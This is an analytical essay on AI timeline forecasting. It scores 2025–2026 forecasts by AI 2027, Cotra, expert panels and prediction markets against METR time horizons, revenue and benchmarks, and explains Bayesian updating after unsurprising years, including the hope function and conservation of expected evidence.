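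Accurate one-year forecasts support a date only if people with other dates forecast less accurately. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026), Lifland observed that the respondents' median date was 2030 and that their benchmark forecasts were about right, which would "naively indicate" that the world was on track for 2030. But people with later dates forecast the same benchmarks just as well, so the same reasoning would put the world on track for their dates too.

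Similarly, tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. This is weaker evidence about AI than it sounds, because most of those questions weren't about AI, but it does mean that no one's short-run accuracy is yet a strong reason to trust their long-run forecasts.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed story in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. It includes figures for benchmark scores, revenue, computing power and other measures. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) converts each figure into a pace, where 1 means reality is on the story's schedule and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast.

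The headline result for 2025 was about 65%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached roughly $20 billion, a little ahead of the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%.

How one averages makes a large difference. Seven of the 15 individual predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly as expected. If every prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75% and the median 84%. The forecasters prefer to average within each category before combining the categories, which gives 58 to 66%. An invented case shows why the numbers move so much. Suppose seven predictions about computing power all have a pace of 1, and eight others, spread over three categories, all have a pace of 0.5. The average over predictions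 is

(7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) / 15 = 73%

and the average over the four categories is

(1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 62.5%

The world is the same in both. The forecasters have a decent reason for their choice, since they were more sure about how much computing power there would be than about what AI could do with it.

A single prediction can be ambiguous in the same way. METR's time horizon at 80% success was advancing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the scenario's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the forecasters originally published, because that graph contained an error. The speed-up that AI gives to AI research also looks badly behind schedule, mainly because the forecasters now think they overestimated it at the start of 2025, not because they misjudged how fast it would grow.

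By August 2026 the same forecasters put the pace at roughly 70 to 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% as his working figure. Some of the rise since the first grading may reflect faster progress, but some may come from dropping the old mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. Their worst miss was now public attention to AI, which has little to do with how fast the technology improves. Leaving it out would have raised the figure.

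These percentages don't really measure surprise, because a story doesn't come with probabilities. In the scenario's forecasting model, the runs that matched the story had a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027. Lifland's own median for that milestone was 2030, so he should have expected reality to lag behind the story, and a pace of 65% would not have greatly surprised someone with his views. It would have been a clear downward surprise for a reader who took *AI 2027* as a median forecast.

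### 2026 so far

AI Digest's second survey, for 2026, closed on 25 January and covered benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and the speed-up from AI. Its questions are about the end of the year, so for now the evidence comes from individual forecasts, expert panels and betting markets.

Cotra posted her forecasts on Planned Obsolescence on 14 January. Three of them concern quantities with a clear trend.

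| Quantity at the end of 2026 | Figure when she forecast | Her median | 20th to 80th percentile | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 50% time horizon | 4 h 49 min | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours | at least 16 hours (May) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | none given | 167 (September) |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5bn | $110bn | $60bn to $300bn | about $135bn, without xAI (July to September) |

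In March, she wrote on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her forecasts for software, including the time horizon, had been much too conservative. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, which pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by December, and she had raised this to 24 in case the recent faster trend was real. But in February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after the previous record holder. Though the estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. With ten months of the year left, she guessed that the true figure in December would be over 100 hours. Even one doubling every four months would raise the horizon from 12 hours to nearly 70 by then.

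Cotra, who by then worked at METR, also doubted that its staff could build tasks long enough to measure this. Her forecast may therefore never be scored precisely, and the surprise rests partly on her judgment of what the model could do. But the AI Futures Project forecasters made a similar judgment in April, writing that AI's ability to do coding work on its own had improved faster than they expected over the previous three to five months.

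The capabilities index has been much closer to her forecast than the time horizon, which shocked her, even though both comparisons cover the same models in the same year. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra gives the model 167 points, a few points above a straight line from 154 to 169 at that date.

Revenue is also above her median, although the figures come from unnamed sources. Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) put Anthropic above $65 billion at the end of July, and Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* put OpenAI close to $70 billion in late September. If those figures are right, these two companies together had already passed her December median for all three combined. The total is still inside her range, whose 80th percentile is five times its 20th. She set that range just after being wrong about revenue by nearly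 a factor of two.

Cotra also listed ten tasks, giving AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each of the other five. She scored them as of 13 August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Of the easier tasks, AI had finished Pokémon games with little special help, and several systems had earned perfect marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, including on its hardest problem. AI could probably also make a passable visual novel. She thought a four-minute video with a coherent plot was on track and was unsure whether an AI could yet organise a child's birthday party. Of the harder tasks, she counted only one as beaten, and only "in spirit", because AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions but it wasn't clear that they could write up the results well enough for a top journal. AI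 was not close to planning a wedding for 100 guests.

She says AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. A rough check supports the lower end of that range. Her probabilities imply about five successes by December (four of the easier tasks and one of the harder). By mid-August, with 62% of the year gone, she could count about four, which is 80% of the expected total, or 1.3 times the expected pace if successes arrive evenly. But the year could easily end with five or six successes, in which case her probabilities would look very good. She warns that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

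Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel fared worse. The institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters. In November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing. This result should be read with caution because, as a reader noted in the comments, the section had only 15 problems, so one lucky answer could add almost seven percentage points. GPT-5.2 had solved five problems, while the earlier leading models had solved only one each, though three different ones between them.

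The same thing happened in the spring, on firmer data. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panellists forecast the best time horizon at 80% success for the end of the year, from a baseline of 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's median, and the experts' median could be right only if progress nearly stopped for the rest of the year. If the time horizon doubled every four months, it would reach about 12 hours in December.

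The reason is that the experts expected horizons to grow much more slowly than before. Their median date for an 8-hour horizon was 2030. Together with their median of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, that implies one doubling about every three years, after a period in which horizons had doubled every few months. Medians for separate questions don't have to be consistent, but the difference in doubling times is too large for that to explain it. The superforecasters' date was 2028, so they expected faster progress than the experts, the reverse of the 2022 tournament.

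Traders on the play-money site Manifold bet on the questions from AI Digest's 2026 survey, and did better on METR's trend than on mathematics. In early 2026, the median in *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* was just under four months, close to the recent trend, with an 18% chance of less than three. The odds in *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, which covers the benchmark's hardest tier, centred on 60 to 70%, with only a 4% chance of 90% or more. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the problem set, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* If the market is resolved using that version, the outcome carries 4.6 bits of surprisal.

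### Which years were unsurprising, and for whom

On benchmarks, 2025 has the best claim to being a year without major surprises, but that depends on when the forecasts were made. People who answered the survey before o3 was announced got FrontierMath badly wrong. If AI Digest had closed the survey a few weeks earlier, 2025 would have looked like another year in which AI progress in mathematics beat the forecasts. The announcement came in 2024, a year for which none of these contests recorded comparable forecasts. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given a 2.3% chance to the mathematical gold medal that AI achieved in 2025.

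That is to be expected when forecasters have the rate of progress slightly wrong. Suppose someone thinks time horizons double every seven months when they really double every four. Their forecast will be too low by a factor of about 2.4 after one year, which a wide forecast range can cover, and by a factor of more than 14 after three years. If they make a new forecast every January from the latest figures, they may never be badly surprised, even though their original three-year forecast was far too low.

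Revenue in 2025 surprised many forecasters, though not all. *AI 2027* had come close on OpenAI's revenue, but the total for the three companies was nearly double the median forecast in a survey whose respondents were unusually optimistic about AI. Of the respondents who gave a range, about two-fifths gave one that did not include the actual total. Public concern about AI, however, was lower than respondents had forecast. Whether they underestimated or overestimated the year therefore depends on whether one cares more about AI's effect on the economy or its place in politics.

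AI progress in 2026 surprised most of these forecasters. It exceeded the expert panel's forecasts for both programming and time horizons, the bettors' for mathematics and Cotra's for software. Then, in November, METR's findings about Anthropic led Lifland and colleagues to revise their forecasts sharply. But revenue has stayed within Cotra's range, and the capabilities index rose quickly but about as much as she forecast, so a forecaster who followed only the index would have found little surprising in 2026.

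## What an unsurprising year does to a timeline

After an unsurprising year, a forecaster knows that the milestone has not arrived, which pushes the timeline later. The forecaster also knows that AI improved about as fast as expected, which mostly narrows the range of likely dates.

### When the milestone does not arrive

Let F(t) be the probability, in the original forecast, that the milestone arrives by the end of year t. If year 1 passes without it, the forecaster has to drop every possibility in which it arrived that year and scale up the others until they add to 100% again. The new probability of arrival by year T is

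(F(T) − F(1)) / (1 − F(1))

For example, a forecast might give a 5% chance of arrival in the first year and a 50% chance by the end of year eight. If the first year passes without arrival, the chance by the end of year eight falls to 45/95, or 47.4%. The new median is the date by which the original forecast gave 52.5%, which is the first year's 5% plus half of the remaining 95%. If the forecast gave about 6% to each year around year eight, the median moves about five months later.

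As a rule of thumb, the median moves later by half the probability of the empty year, divided by the probability per year around the old median. The size of the delay therefore depends heavily on the shape of the forecast. The table includes Anna's and Ben's forecasts from the first section, with linear interpolation between their dates.

| Forecast | Chance given to the first year | Slip in the median after an empty year | Chance for the following year |
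|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: fairly sure of a date six years away | 1% | about 1 month | rises |
| Equal probability for each of the next eight years (80% in all), and 20% for later or never | 10% | 6 months | rises |
| The same chance every year until the milestone arrives | 8.3% | 12 months | stays the same |
| Ben: perhaps very soon, perhaps decades away | 12% | about 29 months | falls |

If general AI depends on a breakthrough that has an 8.3% chance of coming each year, the median arrival date is eight years away. After a year without the breakthrough, the median is still eight years away, so the forecast date moves back by a year. A forecaster who holds this view can consistently say every January that general AI is eight years off, though it may sound evasive.

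Ben's median moves more than two years later, because a year without major surprises is evidence against the scenarios in his forecast where the milestone was close.

Anthropic's forecast may soon provide a real example. In March 2025 the company told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI", with abilities that match or exceed a Nobel Prize winner's in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt treats this as a probability of about 50%, and thinks another Anthropic statement implies perhaps 80% by January 2029. On those numbers, if powerful AI hasn't arrived by mid-2027, that alone should lower Anthropic's probability for January 2029 from 80% to 60%. Greenblatt gave early 2027 only 6%, so the same delay would lower his probability much less, from 50% to about 47% for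 the date he had considered even odds.

### The letter in the desk

In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (1994), the psychologists Falk, Lipson and Konold tested how well people reason about this kind of waiting. They asked students to imagine looking for a lost letter. There is an 80% chance that an assistant put it in a desk with eight drawers, and if so, it is equally likely to be in any of them. As the searcher opens one empty drawer after another, how likely is it that the letter is in the desk at all, and how likely is it to be in the next drawer?

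It helps to imagine two extra drawers, both locked, that represent the 20% chance that the letter is somewhere else. Each of the ten drawers then has a 10% chance of holding the letter. After i empty drawers, 10 − i remain, and the searcher can open 8 − i of them, so

chance that the letter is in the desk = (8 − i) / (10 − i)

chance that it is in the next drawer = 1 / (10 − i)

One student in the study thought of the two extra locations without help, and Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* solves the puzzle the same way.

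| Empty drawers so far | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Someone who has searched some of a desk's drawers without finding an item should become less confident that it is in the desk, but more confident that it is in the next drawer. The same reasoning applies to a forecaster who thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will automate AI research within eight years, with each year equally likely. After four years without this happening, the forecaster should still give a 67% chance to the remaining four. That is a fall of only 13 percentage points, so the first four years have not refuted the forecast. Most of the fall would come in the last four years, if they also passed without automation.

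People find this hard. Of the 61 students in the main study, 35 saw that the chance for the desk falls and 27 saw that the chance for the next drawer rises, but only 12 saw both. None of them gave a correct set of numbers. In two-thirds of the answers, students kept either the 80% for the desk or the 10% for each drawer constant. One wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Falk and colleagues think many students treated the probability as a property of the desk, like its colour, when it depended on what the searcher knew.

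A forecaster who, out of habit, keeps giving a 50% chance that advanced AI will arrive by 2033 makes the same mistake. Each year that passes without its arrival should lower that probability a little, unless the forecaster has learned something else that raises it.

Students did much better when the researchers drew the two locked drawers on the page. Of 109 students, 44% correctly worked out the chances for the desk and 67% those for the next drawer. The researchers then gave them an equivalent puzzle about a late-night bus that may have stopped running. The bus has a 60% chance of coming within half an hour, and the students had to work out the chance that it will still come in that time after 25 minutes without one. Nobody in this group or an earlier group of 54 found the correct answer, 20%. AI forecasting is more like the bus puzzle than the desk, so using the formula is probably safer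 than trusting intuition.

### Learning the rate of progress

If a year passes without an AI milestone, that fact alone rules out only that year, which moves the expected date later. But forecasters also see how much AI improved during the year, and this evidence can offset the shift.

Here is an invented model. Full automation of AI research requires 10 more doublings of some measure such as METR's time horizon. The forecaster's best guess is that AI will manage 2 doublings a year in the long run, but this rate is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Any single year will also differ from the long-run rate because of luck, release dates and measurement error. Call this noise, and give it a standard deviation of 0.8. Together they give a standard deviation of

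√(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1

for the first year's result. The forecaster's 80% range for that year is therefore about 0.7 to 3.3 doublings.

The year then brings exactly 2. With bell curves, the forecaster should move the estimated rate a fixed share of the way from the old estimate to the new observation, and that share is

0.6² / (0.6² + 0.8²) = 0.36

Because the observation equals the old estimate, the estimate stays at 2 a year (a fast or slow year would have moved it). The uncertainty about the rate still shrinks:

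1 / √(1/0.6² + 1/0.8²) = 0.48

Eight doublings remain, and at 2 a year they will take four more years. The median is still the end of year 5.

| | Before the year | After the year |
|---|---|---|
| Median | year 5 | year 5 |
| 80% range | year 3.6 to year 8.1 | year 4.1 to year 6.8 |
| Chance of arrival by year 4 | 20% | 8% |
| Chance of arrival by year 6 | 71% | 80% |
| Chance of arrival after year 8 | 11% | 4% |

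(These figures leave out the noise in later years, which would make both ranges a little wider.)

The median date doesn't move later, because ten doublings in the first year were practically impossible, so the forecaster learns nothing from their absence. Very early and very late dates both become less likely. Someone worried about AI arriving by year 4 has good reason to worry less, but someone who has to be ready by year 6 should feel more pressure than before.

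About half of the narrowing would happen even if the forecaster learned nothing about the rate. Two of the ten doublings are now complete, so a mistake about the rate affects only the other eight. With the standard deviation still at 0.6, the 80% range would run from year 3.9 to year 7.5. The rest of the narrowing comes from a better estimate of the rate.

That second half depends on how much a single year reveals. If the yearly noise had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 0.8, the range after the year would be 3.9 to 7.3, barely narrower than with no learning. The model also assumes that forecasters know how many doublings full automation will take. If a forecaster thinks it might take anywhere from about 6 to 14, a year of steady progress doesn't reduce that uncertainty, and the 80% range narrows by only about a fifth, compared with two-fifths in the original model. Many disagreements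 about AI timelines are about how much progress full automation requires, so real forecasters should expect less narrowing than the table shows.

### Greenblatt's forecast after GPT-5

The model's bell curve puts as much probability on unusually fast progress as on unusually slow progress. A forecaster with a particular reason to expect a jump would react differently to the same steady year. Greenblatt (ryan_greenblatt on LessWrong) was in roughly this position in 2025.

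At the start of that year, he put the chance of AI that could fully automate AI research at 25% by the start of 2029 and 50% by the start of 2033. Soon after GPT-5 came out in August, he lowered these to 15% and 45%.

| Arrival of full automation of AI research | Start of 2025 | After GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 30% |
| 2033 or later | 50% | 55% |

He lowered his probability for the years before 2029 by 10 percentage points, then added five points to 2029 through 2032 and five to later dates.

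Almost all of this change must have come from what he saw AI do, because the passing of time explains very little of it. Suppose he had given a 1% chance to full automation arriving in the first eight months of 2025, which seems generous. When it didn't arrive, his figure for 2029 would have fallen only from 25% to 24.2%, and his figure for 2033 from 50% to 49.5%. For the passing of time alone to lower the 2029 figure to 15%, he would have needed to give those eight months nearly a 12% chance.

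Greenblatt had taken the case for very fast progress in 2025 seriously because AI companies were still using relatively little computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. That seemed to leave room for rapid gains, and larger initial training runs might also have started to bring improvements. By August, companies had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and completed several much larger runs, but he had seen no very large jump in capabilities. METR's time horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024. This was still much slower than he had thought possible, and he suspected that much of the improvement was a one-time jump from o3.

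He thought AI research might start to speed up substantially once AI could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. GPT-5's time horizon at that reliability was 25 minutes, and a working month is about 167 hours, so getting there would take nearly nine doublings. He expected a doubling about every 170 days, which would mean reaching month-long tasks in four years, around August 2029. Reaching them by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, and he gave that about a 25% chance.

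Even then, AI would have to go from month-long benchmark tasks to automating all research engineering, which he guessed would take around two years. Full automation of AI research might then take another three months to a year and a half. Adding the middle values gives a date in 2032. These steps are rough and could overlap with faster progress, but they help explain why he gave 2029 a low probability and 2033 nearly even odds.

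He concluded that most of the ways to reach full automation before 2028 now involved a large breakthrough that broke the existing trend. A few weeks later, in Redwood Research's *trust me bro just one more rl scale*, he counted perhaps two such breakthroughs in about twenty years: deep learning at substantial scale, and possibly the scaling up of generative pretraining. At one per decade, there would be about a one in five chance of another between August 2025 and the start of 2028, and it would have to come early enough to make a difference. This part of his forecast, unlike the part based on METR's trend, behaves like the constant yearly chance in the first table and slips by a year with every year that passes.

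A simple mixture of two scenarios, with invented probabilities, reproduces his numbers. Suppose that in January he gave a 25% chance to a big jump in 2025 and a 75% chance to steady progress.

| | If AI jumps in 2025 | If progress is steady | Overall in January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation by the start of 2029 | 55% | 15% | 25% |
| Full automation by the start of 2033 | 65% | 45% | 50% |

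If he had ruled out the jump completely by August, only the middle column would remain, and its figures are exactly his new forecast.

Greenblatt also gives an argument against part of his own update. He says steady progress in 2025 should make people more confident that METR's trend will continue at a fairly fast rate instead of levelling off soon after GPT-4, which supports arrival by 2033. He finds this argument reasonable but not strong enough to outweigh the absence of unusually fast progress.

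This makes it unclear whether the 2033 figure should have fallen. In the mixture, the probability of arrival by 2033 under steady progress stays at 45% throughout the year. If a steady year had raised it to 50%, his overall figure for 2033 wouldn't have changed. The equivalent figure in the rate model, arrival by year 6, rose by nine percentage points. His uncertainty about the gap between benchmarks and real research is a reason to expect a smaller rise, but even a rise half that size would have cancelled most of the fall. The argument affects the 2029 figure much less, because he didn't think the trend would bring full automation by then.

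He later said that his median for full automation of AI research had moved from about January 2032 to January 2034, and his 25th percentile from about July 2028 to July 2030. His earlier figures put the original median a year later, at the start of 2033. He warned that he had partly reconstructed the old dates from a comment, and that his numbers vary somewhat anyway. The median moved by one or two years, depending on the starting point. Assuming full automation had a 1% chance of arriving in the first eight months, its failure to arrive accounts for about one month of that shift.

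### Whether he overreacted

A reader of the post on Redwood Research's blog asked whether Greenblatt was updating too much on a single model release. OpenAI might have wanted GPT-5 to match its competitors as cheaply as possible, put pressure on Anthropic's prices and avoid alarming the public. In that case, GPT-5 would have looked modest whether or not much faster progress was possible, so it would be weak evidence either way.

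Greenblatt replied that the update "isn't mostly from GPT-5" and that the release was just an occasion to write up his views for the year. His earlier comments support this. Some weeks before the release, he wrote that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 were somewhat worse than the case for fast progress implied, and he worried that he hadn't changed his forecast enough. He predicted a horizon of 2 hours 45 minutes for GPT-5 and said that more than 6 hours would be a large jump. The result was 2 hours 17 minutes, and he had said beforehand that the difference between a 2-hour and a 3-hour horizon was hard to measure.

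GPT-5 alone could not have justified the whole change. If he had given a 10% chance to a horizon above 6 hours, and would have raised his figure for 2029 from 25% to 40% on seeing one, then its absence should have lowered the figure only to

(25% − 10% × 40%) / 90% = 23.3%

The other eight points or so had to come from the rest of the year's evidence.

That evidence had a weakness, because so much of it came from METR. One commenter on the LessWrong version of ryan_greenblatt's post called METR's time horizons the best data available for extrapolation, but said they were only one data set and might not imply what people thought. If the tasks are unrepresentative, testing five models on them repeats the same error five times. In August, Greenblatt had also named other signs of very fast progress, including mostly saturating SWE-bench Verified and scoring perhaps 75 to 80% on Cybench. Some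 of these signs had appeared by the end of 2025, when the best scores were 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 82% on Cybench.

The estimated rate of progress was also faster by then. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts METR's doubling time for 2025 at about 105 days, instead of the 135 he had calculated in August. That is about 3.5 doublings a year rather than 2.7. After stronger models came out, he raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

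A forecaster can be right to lower a probability and right to raise it later, so the reversal doesn't prove that he made a mistake in August. But eight months of data gave him a poor estimate of the year's rate, and the mixture gives 15% only if he rules out a jump entirely. If he had judged August's evidence three times as likely without a jump as with one, the jump would still have had a 10% chance and his figure for 2029 would have been 19%. He seems to have been right to move towards later dates, but he probably moved too far.

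Forecasters can guard against overreacting to a result by deciding in advance how much it should matter. Greenblatt did this for 2026 in his Redwood Research post on Anthropic's prediction. His median expectation was that by the end of the year AI would speed up engineering at AI companies by 1.75 times and would typically complete tasks that take a person nearly a day. If that happened, he wrote, he would probably move to slightly later timelines and cut his chance of full automation before 2029 by a decent amount. He would also become more confident that the current approach to AI would keep improving quickly and would lead to powerful AI within 15 years, and probably within 10. As in the rate model, very early dates would become less likely and arrival within a decade or so would become more likely.

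He says he will probably move his timeline later, but he doesn't do so now because there is also some chance that he will move it much earlier. The most likely update is a small move towards later dates, while the less likely move towards earlier dates would be large.

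## Why big upward and big downward surprises have different effects

Greenblatt's decision not to move his forecast in advance follows from a basic rule about how beliefs can change.

### The average of future beliefs

The rule is conservation of expected evidence: a forecaster's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. It takes two lines to derive. For a hypothesis H and an event E that may or may not happen,

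P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

The first line divides the ways H can be true into those where E happens and those where it doesn't. In the second, P(H | E) is the probability the forecaster will give H after seeing E, and P(H | not E) is the probability they will give H if E doesn't happen. The right-hand side is the average of these two probabilities, weighted by how likely E is to happen or not. LessWrong's reference page *Conservation of Expected Evidence* points out that a small chance of strong evidence in one direction must therefore balance a large chance of weak evidence in the other.

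Beliefs can drift in a predictable direction without breaking the rule, though people often think otherwise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, once complained of watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". Lewis replies in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that the rule fixes only the average of later beliefs, so the possible changes don't have to be symmetric. Suppose someone gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning an election. Good news would raise this to 63%, and bad news would lower it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely as bad, the average is still 60%, but the forecast will usually go up. Similarly, for a question with a deadline, such as whether a head of state will die before the end of the year, the probability falls a little each day the leader survives, with a small chance of a jump to 100%.

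*Somewhat against “just update all the way”* gives the example of someone who believes that AI will cause a catastrophe unless researchers find a way to make it safe, which might happen at any time. Each month without a solution should make this person slightly more worried, and a proven solution would make them much less worried. They would be wrong to jump straight to certainty of catastrophe just because their worry has been rising.

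A forecaster's current probability for an event should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, which limits how likely they can think a large rise is. Suppose a forecaster gives full automation of AI research by 2030 a 10% chance, but also sees a 60% chance of later putting it at 20% or more. The later probabilities would then average at least 12%, because none of them can be below zero, and that contradicts the 10%. In general, the chance that a probability will ever grow to k times its present size is at most 1 in k, so forecasters should see at most a 50% chance of their probability ever doubling and at most a 10% chance of it rising tenfold. A sceptic at 1% must be at least 95% sure of never reaching 20%.

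Predictable updating is a fault when the average doesn't match. Say the forecaster at 10% also thinks there is an 80% chance that next year's models will complete month-long research projects. They admit that seeing this would raise their figure to 20%, and that otherwise it would fall to 5%. The average is

80% × 20% + 20% × 5% = 17%

so at least one of these numbers is wrong. It may be the 10%, because an AI that can do a month's research is easier to dismiss before one has seen it. But the 20% could also be the mistake, if the forecaster expects to be more alarmed than the evidence justifies.

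*Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* discusses the extreme case, in which almost anything a person could learn would move their view in one direction and nothing would move it far in the other. That person should change their view at once. One reader offered the planning fallacy as an example. People plan as if a project will go smoothly, even though any setback would delay it and they would say, if asked, that one is likely.

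Lewis argues that beliefs should usually drift towards whatever one already thinks likely, which is a good rule of thumb with some important exceptions. Suppose a forecaster gives early automation a 25% chance if AI investment holds up for the next two years and a 5% chance if it collapses, and thinks investment has an 80% chance of holding up. Their overall estimate is 21% now and will probably be 25% in two years, so they should expect to become more confident of something they think unlikely.

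### A year without a breakthrough

A second invented forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that we live in a fast world, where 40% of years bring a breakthrough that clearly breaks the trend. In the ordinary world, only 5% of years do.

| The coming year | Probability | Chance of the fast world afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No breakthrough | 86.25% | 17.4% |
| Breakthrough | 13.75% | 72.7% |

The average is still 25%:

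86.25% × 17.4% + 13.75% × 72.7% = 25%

A breakthrough would raise the forecaster's probability by 48 percentage points, and a year without one would lower it by about 8. A breakthrough multiplies the odds on the fast world by 8, while a year without one divides them by about 1.6, so it would take four or five such years to cancel one breakthrough. An unsurprising year should therefore usually move this forecaster a little towards later dates, as Greenblatt expected for himself. Further unsurprising years would lower the forecaster's probability from 17% to 12%, then 8%, then 5%.

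These numbers hold only if the forecaster decides beforehand what counts as a breakthrough. Someone who calls every impressive release a breakthrough will find them in the ordinary world too, so each one should shift the odds by much less than a factor of 8.

People also tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people a simple task in which a signal pointed to one of two equally likely answers, and varied how often the signal was right. People reacted too strongly to signals that were right less than about 60% of the time and too weakly to those right more than about two-thirds of the time. They treated the very weakest signals as if they were twice as strong as they were.

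If the forecaster followed the curve fitted to these results, a breakthrough would raise their estimate from 25% to about 61%, instead of 73%. If they updated once at the end of a quiet year, they would end at 17%, which is about right. But if they updated on the same evidence in twelve monthly steps and overreacted to each small disappointment, they would end at about 12%. This is only a rough guide, since AI forecasting is very different from a laboratory task, but it suggests reviewing a timeline once or twice a year rather than after every release.

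Augenblick and colleagues found a similar pattern in professional markets, using data on more than 20,000 sporting events on a betting exchange and on options on the S&P 500 share index. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and news was weak evidence about it, and too little when the outcome was near. AI timelines concern distant outcomes and depend on a stream of weak signals, so forecasters probably overreact more often than they underreact.

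### Fast years and slow years

Upward surprises have the larger effect in the breakthrough example, but in the rate-learning model from the previous section, downward surprises move the median date more. In that model, full automation is 10 doublings away. The forecaster expects 2 doublings a year, then moves that estimate 36% of the way toward the year's actual result.

| Doublings in the first year | New estimate of the rate | Doublings left | New median | Chance of arrival by year 4 |
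|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.36 a year | 7 | year 4.0 | 52% |
| 2 | 2 a year | 8 | year 5.0 | 8% |
| 1 | 1.64 a year | 9 | year 6.5 | 0.2% |

A year with 3 doublings and a year with 1 are equally surprising, since each is one standard deviation from the forecast. But the fast year moves the median one year earlier, while the slow year moves it a year and a half later.

All of the asymmetry comes from changing the estimated rate, because time is distance divided by rate. Raising the estimate from 2 doublings a year to 3 shortens the time for ten doublings by 1.7 years, from 5 to 3.3. Lowering it from 2 to 1 lengthens the time by 5 years, from 5 to 10. The progress made during the year itself has a symmetric effect. If the forecaster kept the estimated rate at 2, the median would be year 4.5 after the fast year and year 5.5 after the slow one.

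A year with 3 doublings and a year with 1 are equally strong evidence about the rate of progress. The year with 3 is about 6.5 times as likely if the true rate is 2.6 doublings a year as if it is 1.4, and the year with 1 favors the slower rate by the same factor. Their effects on timelines differ because a slow rate adds more years to the wait than a fast rate takes away.

Whether upward or downward surprises matter more therefore depends on the decision at stake and on whether one measures the change in odds or in years. A government may want to know whether it must have safeguards ready by year 4. Before the year began, it put the chance of that at 20%. The fast year raises this chance by 32 percentage points, while the slow year can lower it by at most 20. A pension fund that cares about the average date over several decades should worry more about the slow year.

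Forecasters usually give some weight to both models. They may expect steady progress at an uncertain rate, along with a small chance of a breakthrough each year. After an ordinary year, the steady part of the forecast hardly changes and the breakthrough part moves later, so the overall forecast moves slightly later.

### Jumps are easier to see than plateaus

A jump in AI progress is easier to establish than a halt. A single model that does something new proves that AI can do it, but a disappointing model is much weaker evidence that progress has stopped, because the company may have built it to be cheap, the test may be faulty, or a competitor may release something better next month.

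Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI progress has reached a plateau. Each major release has a 70% chance of setting a clear new record if progress is continuing, and a 20% chance on a plateau, because of luck and measurement error. A release that fails to set a record is therefore about 2.7 times as likely on a plateau (80% versus 30%). One such release raises the forecaster's probability of a plateau from 10% to 23%, two raise it to 44%, and three raise it to 68%. By contrast, suppose the forecaster also gives a 10% chance that progress has sped up, and then sees a release that had a 20% chance of appearing if progress had sped up and a 1% chance if it had not. That one release raises the probability of a speedup to 69%.

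An apparent jump can also be a measurement error, especially when the estimate is as uncertain as METR's early one for Claude Opus 4.6. If there were a 5% chance of a mistaken reading that large without a speed-up, the same release would raise the probability of a speed-up from 10% to only 31%.

For these reasons, we would expect timelines to shorten suddenly, after particular releases, and lengthen gradually. Many people lengthen theirs too soon. Wiblin observes that from 2022 to 2025, people kept predicting that AI progress was about to stall, and it never did.

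### One-time jumps and lasting changes of pace

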